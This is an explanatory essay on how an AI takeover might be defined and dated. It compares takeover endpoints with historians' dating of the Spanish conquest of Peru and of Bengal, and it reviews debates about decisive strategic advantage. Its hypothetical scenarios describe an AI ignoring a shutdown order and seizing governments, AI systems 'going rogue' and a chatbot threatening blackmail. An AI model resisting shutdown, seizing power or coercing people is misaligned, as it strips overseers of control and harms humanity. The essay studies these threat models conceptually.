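# When an AI takeover would be complete: the endpoints implied by definitions of takeover and human disempowerment

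## What does it mean to say that AI has taken over?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, against human wishes, replace humans in deciding the course of civilisation. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised early versions of this worry (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and experts still disagree about whether such an event could happen. An endpoint is the event or condition at which a takeover counts as having happened under a given definition. Writers on AI risk use different endpoints, often without saying which one they mean.

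An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that in 2043 an AI system, which a large company built to run logistics and research, becomes able to defeat every army, government and rival AI that might oppose it, even if they joined forces. Its objectives differ from the ones its builders intended. It does not use its advantage, and a year later parliaments still pass budgets, courts still sit, and people go about their lives as before. Suppose also that the last realistic chance to prevent this was lost in 2040, when treaty negotiations collapsed. Nobody has yet ordered the system to shut down, so nobody knows whether it would comply.

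People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether AI has taken over, without any of them being mistaken, because they define takeover differently. In one hypothetical case, an AI system in 2044 is too powerful for any possible alliance to beat but has stayed idle. A military strategist might say that AI took over in 2043, when beating the system became impossible. A campaigner who spent her career trying to prevent a takeover might date it to 2040, because nothing she did after that could have changed the result. A political scientist would probably say that AI has not taken over, because voters and ministers still make the decisions and may go on making them for a century if the system stays idle. An engineer might decline to answer until somebody tried to switch the system off or change its objectives.

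Each has a different endpoint in mind. The strategist means a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The campaigner means the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do so significantly, whether or not any AI yet rules. The political scientist means permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose meaningful influence and every realistic way to restore it. The engineer means the loss of humanity's ability to correct its course, which overlaps with what many writers call loss of control.

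### Takeover, misalignment and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing hardware, energy and political office. The usual argument for taking the possibility of takeover seriously is that if power helps with almost any goal, a capable system that pursues almost any goal has some reason to acquire it. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the argument is strong enough to ask what would follow if they did.

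His definition excludes two other ways people might lose power. A group of humans could use AI to dominate everyone else, or the spread of AI could make the world too complex for people to steer, without any seizure of power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also distinguishes takeover from catastrophes in which some humans control very powerful AI and abuse it.

The words "against human wishes" also exclude some cases in which people give AI systems power willingly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. If people freely let AI systems run companies, courts and armies, and the systems never go rogue, he does not count the result as a loss of control, even if it turns out badly. In his example, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of his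 army. The general has not gone rogue if it invades a neighbour as the dictator intended, but it has if it refuses to give the army back when he asks. So whether a world in which AI systems hold nearly all the power counts as a takeover depends on how they came to hold it and whether they would return it.

Takeover arguments usually begin with misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. This can happen when developers give the system an imperfect stand-in for their real goal. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. It can also happen when a system learns the wrong lesson from its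 training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Other definitions are narrower. In his earlier report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith limits misalignment to unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies another usage, among people mainly concerned about takeover, who call a system misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. On any of these definitions, misalignment is a property of a system, whereas takeover is a change in who decides the course of civilisation. A chatbot that threatens to blackmail a user, as an early version of one leading product did, can be misaligned even if it has almost no power.

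Existential catastrophe is a different concept, concerned with humanity's future. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a surviving civilisation locked into a terrible state. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. The two definitions are close despite their different wording. Ord's does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord explains that he does not mean to exclude the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

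Both definitions depend on the word "potential", which can be read in more than one way. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers reading it as the value of the best future that remains possible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of ever falling. The best future remains possible, so on this reading humanity has lost almost none of its potential, even though it has little chance of reaching that future. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. An existential catastrophe is then, roughly, an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She allows that "a large fraction" might mean 90% or 50%.

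Her reading oddly implies that the idle system of 2043 could already have caused an existential catastrophe, even though nobody's life has changed. Suppose that people had rated the danger at close to zero beforehand, and that the system, once unbeatable, has a 60% chance of eventually destroying everything of value in the human future. The expected value of that future then falls by about 60% when the system becomes unbeatable, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss but not if it is 90%.

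An AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that if AI replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth, the outcome need not be catastrophic from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements had the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter. Carlsmith's 2021 argument has one premise that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and another that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, so a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

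### How the endpoints differ

The strategist and the political scientist disagree about whether power counts before anyone uses it. In ordinary speech it usually does not. Many countries have an army that could overthrow the government, but nobody concludes that the army governs. Bales takes up a tradition in political philosophy that says one party has power over another simply by being able to control what the other does. He judges that if AI systems could control humans without having to take human interests into account, they would plausibly dominate humans even if they never acted. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability of this sort. The campaigner and the engineer care instead about whether people have lost an option they used to have. People can lose an option even when no AI governs or has a decisive strategic advantage, which is how the campaigner arrives at 2040.

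The endpoints also differ in whose power they measure. "Takeover" emphasizes the power AI systems gain and "disempowerment" the power humans lose, and one does not automatically bring the other. Bales gives the example of a researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer, which leaves both her and her patients more able to do what they want. Humans can also lose power without AI systems gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that AI can deprive people of it through disruption alone. By that definition, if an AI failure wrecked the world's food supply, humans would lose a great deal of control even though no machine acquired it.

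Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control" to "AI takeover" partly because "takeover" suggests to him a single coordinated effort. He thinks many AI systems with different aims might fight, trade and compete among themselves and still collectively end up with all the power. He observes that humans became the dominant species in much the same way, without any one group organising it. A definition of takeover that requires a single AI ruler would exclude this outcome.

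A measure of human loss has to specify which humans. Chin and colleagues stress that control depends on who holds it and at what level, so one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it. Most people alive today have very little say over where civilisation is going. Bales's notion of disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, accounts for this by counting influence from any human, even the whims of a lone dictator. That makes the test demanding, because a world in which one person commanded the machines and nobody else had any influence would not fully meet it.

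Calling a takeover permanent makes a claim about every later year, while the question of whether a system could defeat all its opponents today, however hard to answer, concerns only the present. Greaves describes an observer speaking shortly after a totalitarian regime has used AI to take over the world, apparently for good. If existential catastrophe means an event that in fact costs humanity most of the value of its future, the observer cannot be sure that one has occurred, because the regime might yet fall. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date establishes that a collapse of civilisation is irreversible. Anyone who uses a permanent endpoint must therefore either wait indefinitely to date it or settle for a judgement of how probable it is that the endpoint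 has been reached.

| Endpoint | What it describes | Whose power it measures | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | A capability, used or unused | The AI system's, against all opponents | The present |
| Point of no return | A lost option | That of people trying to reduce AI risk | The present and everything after it |
| Permanent disempowerment | Influence that humans no longer exercise and cannot restore | Humanity's | All future time |
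| Loss of the ability to correct course | A lost option | Humanity's, over AI systems and its own direction | Varies with whether the definition allows control to return |

### Why the choice matters

The invented case continues in 2047, when the company orders a shutdown and the system ignores it. In 2051 the system takes command of the world's governments, and in 2058 the last group of people with any realistic hope of reversing this gives up. Two forecasters could agree on all of these events and still disagree, by as much as eighteen years, about when AI took over. If they had bet on whether it would happen before 2050, the one who counts the unbeatable lead of 2043 as a takeover would claim to have won, and the one who requires AI to govern would disagree.

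People who want to reduce AI risk also use forecasts of the takeover date to plan their careers, as Daniel Kokotajlo observes in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The obvious reading of that date is the day when AI systems hold firm political control of the world. Someone who reads a forecast of 2051 this way might start a training programme in 2035 that becomes useful only in 2045, when the last chance to prevent the takeover would have passed in 2040.

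Probability estimates also depend on how takeover is defined. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 30% chance that some AI system will become unbeatable this century, that two in three such systems would seize power, and that three in four of those seizures would be permanent. If one uses "takeover" to mean that an AI system becomes unbeatable, she will report 30%. If the other uses it to mean permanent AI rule, he will multiply the three figures and report 15%. She will look twice as worried as he is, although they agree on all three figures. Averaging their reports would give 22.5%, which matches neither forecaster's estimate for either endpoint. For the same reason, two people who both report 20% may hold quite different views of the future. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different endpoint criteria or time horizons cannot be combined directly.

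## How have historians decided when a conquest was complete?

Historians have the same trouble with conquests. They can agree about every battle and treaty and still differ by decades over when a conquest ended, because they use different completion criteria. A completion criterion is the test by which a historian dates the end of a conquest. At least five are possible:

- No army that the defenders could raise would beat the invader in the field.
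- The ruler or the capital has fallen.
- The last realistic attempt to expel the invader has failed.
- The last independent state of the conquered people has ended.
- The conquered can no longer organise a joint response.

The fall of a ruler or a capital is the easiest to date because it usually happens publicly on a particular day, but the losing side may still have armies in the country afterwards. It is harder to tell when an invader has become unbeatable, because that depends on battles that may never happen. Historians have to judge which attempts at expulsion were realistic before they can identify the last one. They also have to decide what counts as independence before they can identify the last independent state, which is difficult when a ruler signs a treaty of submission and then carries on as before. People who cannot agree on a leader or a plan can lose the ability to organise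 a joint response while they are still numerous, armed and hostile.

### Peru from Cajamarca to Vilcabamba

On 16 November 1532, in the plaza of the Inca town of Cajamarca, Francisco Pizarro's 168 Spaniards ambushed the Inca king Atahualpa, seized him and massacred his guards. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* calls the ambush only one piece of the conquest. Atahualpa's generals still had large armies, and Pizarro kept him alive because they still obeyed him. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in the middle of 1533 and entered Cuzco, the imperial capital, on 15 November 1533. The conquest was therefore complete on the day of the ambush if the test is the ruler's capture, but almost a year later if the test is the capital's fall.

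Pizarro then installed a young Inca prince, Manco Inca, as a friendly ruler. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco from that May until March 1537. His forces wiped out four columns sent from Lima to relieve the city, and in January 1537 they beat a Spanish expedition at the fortress town of Ollantaytambo, but they did not retake Cuzco. *Vilcabamba and the Archaeology of Inca Resistance* (Bauer, Fonseca Santa Cruz and Aráoz Silva, 2015) dates Manco's retreat into Vilcabamba, a mountainous region north-west of Cuzco, to early July 1537.

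The siege is the best candidate for the last realistic attempt to expel the Spaniards, because no later Inca army came as close. But the Spaniards spent much of the next decade fighting one another. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* recounts that they executed Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro in 1538, that Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541, and that in 1546 Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo led a revolt against the king of Spain and killed the viceroy. A historian who thinks a well-timed Inca attack could have succeeded in those years will date the last chance after 1537, and no experiment could settle the question.

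The Spaniards could still lose battles after the siege failed. In 1538 Manco surrounded and defeated an exhausted Spanish contingent near the town of Oncoy. His men raided the road between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards founded the town that is now Ayacucho to protect it. In 1539 Gonzalo Pizarro led an expedition into Vilcabamba, lost several men in a battle on a ridge, and left after about two months without finding Manco. The Spaniards were therefore not yet unbeatable by 1538 if that means the defenders could no longer win a battle, but they may have been unbeatable a year or more earlier if it means the defenders could no longer win the war.

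Inca rule continued at Vilcabamba after Spanish refugees murdered Manco in 1544. Manco's eldest son, Sayri Tupac, negotiated with the Spanish for years and then left to live on a rich estate near Cuzco. He died around 1560, and his brother Titu Cusi Yupanqui went on ruling in the mountains. Titu Cusi later signed the Treaty of Acobamba, conceding to Spanish rule, accepting a Spanish overseer and agreeing to become a Christian. In return he received an amnesty and a promise that his son would marry the heiress to that estate. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* dates the treaty to August 1566, while Bauer and colleagues date it to 1565.

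The last independent Inca state formally ended with that treaty, but Titu Cusi stayed where he was and decided who could come in. When two missionaries visited his capital in 1570, he kept them outside the city. They burned an important shrine soon afterwards, and he expelled one and let the other remain. The state did not actually end until after his sudden death in 1571. His followers killed the remaining missionary and then a Spanish envoy, and Viceroy Francisco de Toledo declared war. On 24 June 1572, several hundred Spaniards and their Andean allies entered the city of Vilcabamba, which was still smouldering because its inhabitants had set fire to it before fleeing. The Spaniards caught Titu Cusi's successor, Tupac Amaru, in August and beheaded him in Cuzco on 24 September.

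*Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* treats that execution as the end of organised resistance to Spanish rule. It is less clear whether the execution also ended the conquered peoples' ability to respond together, partly because they had never been united. Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his half-brother when Pizarro arrived. The Huanca, Cañari and Chachapoya peoples, whom the Incas had subdued, sided with the Spaniards. Manco's half-brother helped to hunt him in 1537, and many of the soldiers who took Vilcabamba in 1572 were sons of Spanish men and noble Andean women who could trace their descent from Inca rulers. Epidemics had also killed most of the population, which by rough estimates fell from 10–15 million in 1520 to under 3 million half a century later. Yet according to ICT's *Lost Incan City, Last Refuge of Warrior Túpac Amaru, Found at Last*, the leader of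 another revolt took Tupac Amaru's name in 1780. People in the Andes had either kept some ability to respond together or regained it after two centuries.

| Completion criterion | Event in Peru | Date | Time since Cajamarca |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler falls | Capture of Atahualpa | November 1532 | None |
| The capital falls | Spaniards enter Cuzco | November 1533 | 1 year |
| The last realistic attempt at expulsion fails | Manco Inca gives up the siege of Cuzco | March 1537 | Just over 4 years |
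| The invader becomes unbeatable in the field | Some time after the Inca victory near Oncoy, if single battles count | After 1538 | At least 5 years |
| The last independent state ends | Treaty of Acobamba, or the fall of Vilcabamba | 1565 or 1566, or June 1572 | About 33 years, or nearly 40 |
| The conquered can no longer organise a joint response | Execution of Tupac Amaru, unless the revolt of 1780 counts against it | September 1572 or later | Nearly 40 years or more |

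Historians who agree on the events of the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire can still say it took one year or forty, depending on whether they end it with the fall of Cuzco or the fall of Vilcabamba.

### Why conquerors declared victory early

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquerors themselves spread the idea of a quick and finished conquest, which he calls the "myth of completion". According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the Spanish crown left these expeditions to men who paid their own way, selling them contracts and granting them titles. Those who fell short of what the crown counted as success risked prison, so they had good reason to report success before they had achieved it. When Francisco de Montejo sought royal approval for his expedition to Yucatán, he assured the king that the land was worth having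 and exaggerated how much of it the Spaniards already held. Hernán Cortés had written in much the same way from the coast of Mexico about ten years earlier.

Such letters belonged to a recognised type of document, the *probanza de mérito* or proof of merit. Far Outliers' *Origins of the Conquistador Genre* (2012) traces it to the wars in which Christian kingdoms took Spain and Portugal from Muslim rulers. When a conqueror had finished exploring, conquering and settling, he sent the crown a report that described the new lands and asked for offices, titles and pensions. Admitting that the conquest was incomplete would have weakened his petition.

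The last campaign in Peru fits this pattern. Martín Hurtado de Arbieto, who commanded the Spanish force, reported to Viceroy Toledo three days after entering the burnt and empty city of Vilcabamba. Toledo appointed him governor of the region for two lifetimes on 29 July 1572, according to Bauer and colleagues' chronology. Tupac Amaru was still free, and the Spaniards did not catch him for about another two weeks.

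Declaring victory early also let the Spaniards describe further fighting in a region as "pacification" and treat people who resisted as traitors, whom they could put to death. Restall's example is Yucatán, where historians still write of a "Great Maya Revolt" although the Maya were resisting a conquest that had not yet succeeded. In Mexico, a year after Cortés took the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan in 1521, the Spaniards were still strengthening their fortifications and relying on indigenous allies. For a long time afterwards, they let many communities govern themselves as long as these supplied labour and crops. Restall applies the historian James Lockhart's idea of "double mistaken identity" to this arrangement. The Spaniards believed they ruled these communities, the communities believed they still answered to their own leaders, and each side was partly right.

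*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, complained that earlier historians had already discredited much of what Restall attacks and that he sometimes sets up straw men. This criticism concerns how many readers still believed the myths, not his account of why the conquerors exaggerated, which rests on their contracts and letters.

Restall's stronger claim, according to Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books on the subject, is that the conquest was never complete in the sixteenth century. Whether that is true depends on the criterion. The conquest of the Incas was complete in 1572 if the criterion is the end of the last Inca state, but it remained incomplete throughout the century if surviving self-government, religion and language count. R. Alan Covey, one of the historians under review,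 also counts Toledo's later efforts to uproot Andean communities from their lands and burn their land titles as part of the conquest.

Dyck thinks historians can no longer end the story of conquest in 1521 or 1533 and should carry it into the present. That is good advice for writing about the consequences of conquest, but it can't be used to date the end of one, because it treats the conquest as still going on.

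### Bengal, a conquest without a decisive day

The conquest of Bengal is harder to date than that of Peru because there was no day on which power plainly changed hands. Bengal was one of the richest provinces in India when the East India Company, an English trading corporation with its own army, conquered it. On 23 June 1757, at Plassey, Company forces under Robert Clive defeated Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab, or governor, who ruled Bengal. One of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed in advance to betray him. The Company made Mir Jafar the next nawab, and he ruled with the same title and the same court.

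The Company replaced the nawab Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim in 1760, and Mir Qasim went to war with it in 1763. In October 1764, at Buxar, the Company beat an alliance of Mir Qasim, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. No one seriously tried to drive it out of Bengal again for a very long time. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring territories, in return for a yearly payment. The Company now had the revenue to pay for armies, but in law it was a tax official of the emperor it had defeated.

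For several years the Company left tax collection to Indian deputies. A merchant in Bengal in 1766 would still have lived under a nawab, paid his taxes to Indian officials and used coins struck in the emperor's name. The Company kept a Mughal emperor's name on its coins until 1835. An emperor still lived in Delhi in May 1857, when Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal Army mutinied, marched there and made him the figurehead of a rebellion that spread across northern India. The British retook the city that September and exiled him the following year.

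The conquest of Bengal was complete in 1757 if the test is the fall of a ruler, in 1764 if it is the last serious attempt at expulsion, and in 1765 if it is control of the revenue, which is separate from the five tests above. The end of an independent state does not give a date, because Bengal's nawabs had always been subjects of the emperor in name, and the Company took over that arrangement rather than abolishing it. The ability to organise a joint response is the most troublesome test, since the largest joint response came a hundred years after Plassey, partly from soldiers whom the Company had armed and trained. It gathered around an emperor who had held no real power for decades, which shows that people can still unite behind an office that exists only in name.

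### Did the Spaniards conquer anyone?

The same problem arose in a forum exchange about the conquistadors that was part of a discussion of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had used three conquerors as precedents for an AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He then decided to test his views against a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he listed forecasts of what he would find and asked others for theirs. One respondent answered "They didn't" to the question of how the Europeans had conquered these places, and told him to start with Restall's book instead.

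The respondent accepted that the famous battles had happened but argued that modern readers misunderstand their significance, and that calling the Spaniards conquerors means accepting their own propaganda. In this account, Cortés and Pizarro used local allies to bring down two fairly new and very unpopular empires. Most people in the region had never been under the firm control of those empires, and they did not come under Spanish control until much later. Conditions in the silver mines were horrific, but only a very small share of the population worked there. The Spaniards had far less control than Germany had over occupied Poland or France in the Second World War.

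Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander had not conquered Persia and Genghis Khan had not conquered China. He cared about the window of opportunity for resistance, so he counted a country as conquered once its people had no realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences took a century to arrive. He chose this test because he was interested in AI and wanted to know how long people would have to react.

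Kokotajlo also wrote that he agreed with most of the respondent's factual claims, so they disagreed mainly about the criterion. The respondent was asking when the Spaniards controlled the population, while Kokotajlo was asking when the population ran out of chances to remove them. By Kokotajlo's test, the conquest of Peru was complete in 1537 if the siege of Cuzco was the last real chance. By the respondent's test, it was complete much later, and possibly not within the sixteenth century.

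Kokotajlo believed that the window had closed quickly, but he admitted that he knew little of the later history and suggested that the Spaniards might have stayed because too few people wanted them gone. This matters for any criterion that relies on failed attempts, because if hardly anyone tries to expel an invader, the lack of successes does not show that success was impossible. Some groups in Peru may not have wanted the Spaniards gone. The Cañari and Chachapoya helped the Spaniards take Vilcabamba, and Toledo rewarded both groups with exemption from taxes.

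### Where the comparison breaks down

Historians date conquests with hindsight. The siege of Cuzco looks like the last realistic attempt because historians know that no better one followed in the next thirty-five years. Manco couldn't have known that, and in 1538, after his victory near Oncoy, he might reasonably have thought that his best chance was still to come. Kokotajlo's respondent similarly argued that the age of Cortés looked different in 1800, when much of the Americas was outside the control of any single power, than it would in 1890. People living through an AI takeover would also lack hindsight, and if it ended in human extinction, no later historians could correct their judgment.

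The Spaniards also needed the people they conquered. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* noted that the Spaniards did not at first speak the local languages, worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. More direct control took an extremely long time, and by the commenter's account the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Much of the autonomy that leads Restall to call the conquest incomplete survived because self-governing communities were useful to their rulers. AI systems that could do all the work themselves would have no such reason to leave people in charge of anything, so past conquests, which were slow and partial, may be a poor guide to how much human influence would survive a takeover.

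Conquests were also local. When Tupac Amaru fled Vilcabamba, he was trying to reach the Pilcosuni, a people beyond Spanish control. About a decade later, Hurtado de Arbieto led an expedition into their territory and came back badly wounded. A worldwide takeover would leave no free territory to flee to and no outside human power that might intervene, which would remove one of the ways conquered peoples have recovered their independence.

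Finally, Pizarro came from outside and had to fight his way in, whereas people are installing AI systems in their own companies, armies and governments. Bengal is a closer comparison than Peru here, since the Company gained much of its power through existing offices, with the sometimes forced consent of the people who held them. But the Company's human directors answered to the British Parliament, which eventually took India away from them. An AI system might not answer to anyone in that way. Kokotajlo cautioned that his conquistador examples prove nothing about AI.

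## Is takeover complete once an AI could win any conflict?

The historians' test of whether any army could still beat the invader is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes the definition as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination", where the bracketed words are Sotala's. According to Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom was asking whether any single AI project would get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. So the state or company that controls the project could also hold the advantage.

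### What the definition requires

The definition covers only what the holder could do. Bostrom asked separately whether the holder would form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. He thought an AI would be more likely to do so than a group of humans. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over the world, or might try and fail through bad luck. A decisive strategic advantage therefore makes victory possible, and probably likely, but not certain.

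The advantage also depends on how strong everyone else is. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The holder must be able to beat all its rivals together, not just any one of them. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) claims that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. By Bostrom's definition, none of them had a decisive strategic advantage, because the others did resist. A holder can also lose the advantage if its rivals catch up, even if it has not become weaker.

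Grace points out that a very capable AI may have no strategic advantage. Copies of one AI program might together do more valuable work than all of humanity, but if different companies and governments control them and they do not act together, they are not a single contender for power. It also matters whether the AI or its owner holds the advantage, since a human conquest using obedient AI systems is not an AI takeover.

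Sotala thinks writers on AI risk should also worry about AIs that fall short of Bostrom's standard. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI good enough at biological warfare might reach this level while being mediocre at everything else. It might destroy civilisation in an attack that also destroyed the computers it ran on, and so never rule anyone. A major strategic advantage is therefore a poor endpoint for takeover, because it is defined by the harm an AI could do and not by who would be in charge afterwards.

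### How large must the lead be?

Many people have argued that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it would have to outmatch the rest of the world combined. In a contribution to Grace's guide, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this argument: a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, so it will do better to sell the technology than to hoard it, and the technology will spread. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter objected that the team would not need half the world economy if it could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would only put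 the team on par with a budget of about $10 trillion, a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also expected others to confiscate a rich firm's assets before the firm could start stealing theirs.

Kokotajlo's 2019 post accepts, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a scenario known as soft takeoff. He still puts the chance that some project or AI will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had an edge over the entire world of 1910 roughly equal to a 400-point Elo advantage in chess, which wins about 90% of the time. If a thirty-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, he reasons, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times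 faster.

He then explains how a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose the world publishes 900 useful ideas a year, the leading project discovers another 100 and keeps them secret, and its closest rival discovers and hides 80. After three years the leader can use 3,000 ideas and the rival 2,940. The leader has discovered far fewer ideas than the rest of the world, but it can use more than any rival can, and its lead grows every year. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

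The model compares the leader with each rival separately, but a decisive strategic advantage has to hold against all of them together. If the rivals pooled their secrets, they might have more ideas than the leader. Kokotajlo answered that coalitions to share AI research would be hard to form, and that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain the advantage. That may be right, but a coalition of most of the world's governments and companies would be very different from the small group whose chances were in dispute.

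In his later review, Kokotajlo himself identified a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose everyone discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, which is a lead of three years. If progress becomes ten times faster, rivals can discover 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas, which it cannot easily gain if most of its progress comes from published work that its rivals can also use. He compares the two projects to cars pushed mainly by the same strong wind, where the time between them shrinks dramatically even though the distance grows slightly.

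Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that this effect makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for such an advantage if a project could keep it, and that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, so they mainly disagreed about companies. Kokotajlo imagined a company that had already been taken over by its own AI systems and then gained control of the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting it.

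### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to give a different answer to the claim that an AI must be stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and within about two years he had brought down an empire of several million people. Kokotajlo also cites Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Albuquerque set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and had largely done so by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three men began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and fought their own countrymen along the way.

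Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains this. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He suggests that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents had not. An AI with an edge in software, propaganda and planning might likewise take over without new weapons.

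Critics replied that disease was a major cause of the conquests. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault on the Aztec capital, and Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire during a devastating plague. Kokotajlo at first conceded the point and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only to take and hold ports, so his success does not show that a small force could have conquered a whole healthy empire.

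Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose cases that fit his argument. He answers that three conquerors from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he was not ignoring a long list of failures. He also says that the first two cases led him to expect a third, and that he had not heard of Afonso until he went looking for one on the day he started writing. This reply is reasonable, but it does not explain Yucatán, where the Spaniards had similar weapons and experience and the Maya held out for much longer.

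The Spaniards also had many local allies. Kokotajlo counts about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors on Cortés's side in the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one commenter cited the Spaniards as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, and others objected that the Spaniards had relied on hostages, epidemics and local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too. A takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the fighting stopped.

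His reply makes takeover by a weak AI more plausible, but it does not establish that the Spaniards had a decisive strategic advantage, even over Mexico alone. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, and his army suffered heavy losses. He survived because the city of Tlaxcala took him in, and he would probably have lost if it had turned him away. The term "decisive strategic advantage" becomes useless for forecasting if it applies to everyone who takes a risk and wins, because nobody can then identify such an advantage until the fighting is over. Cortés's diplomatic skill could be counted among the "other advantages" in Bostrom's definition, but doing the same for every unlikely winner would create this problem.

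### Rivalry between states

In 2025 and 2026, writers on strategy used the term mostly for competition between the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build superintelligence could neutralise all its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the term more strictly than Bostrom does, requiring the holder to be able to get its way through every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could conquer the world this year but would lose its lead in three years might meet Bostrom's definition but not this stricter one.

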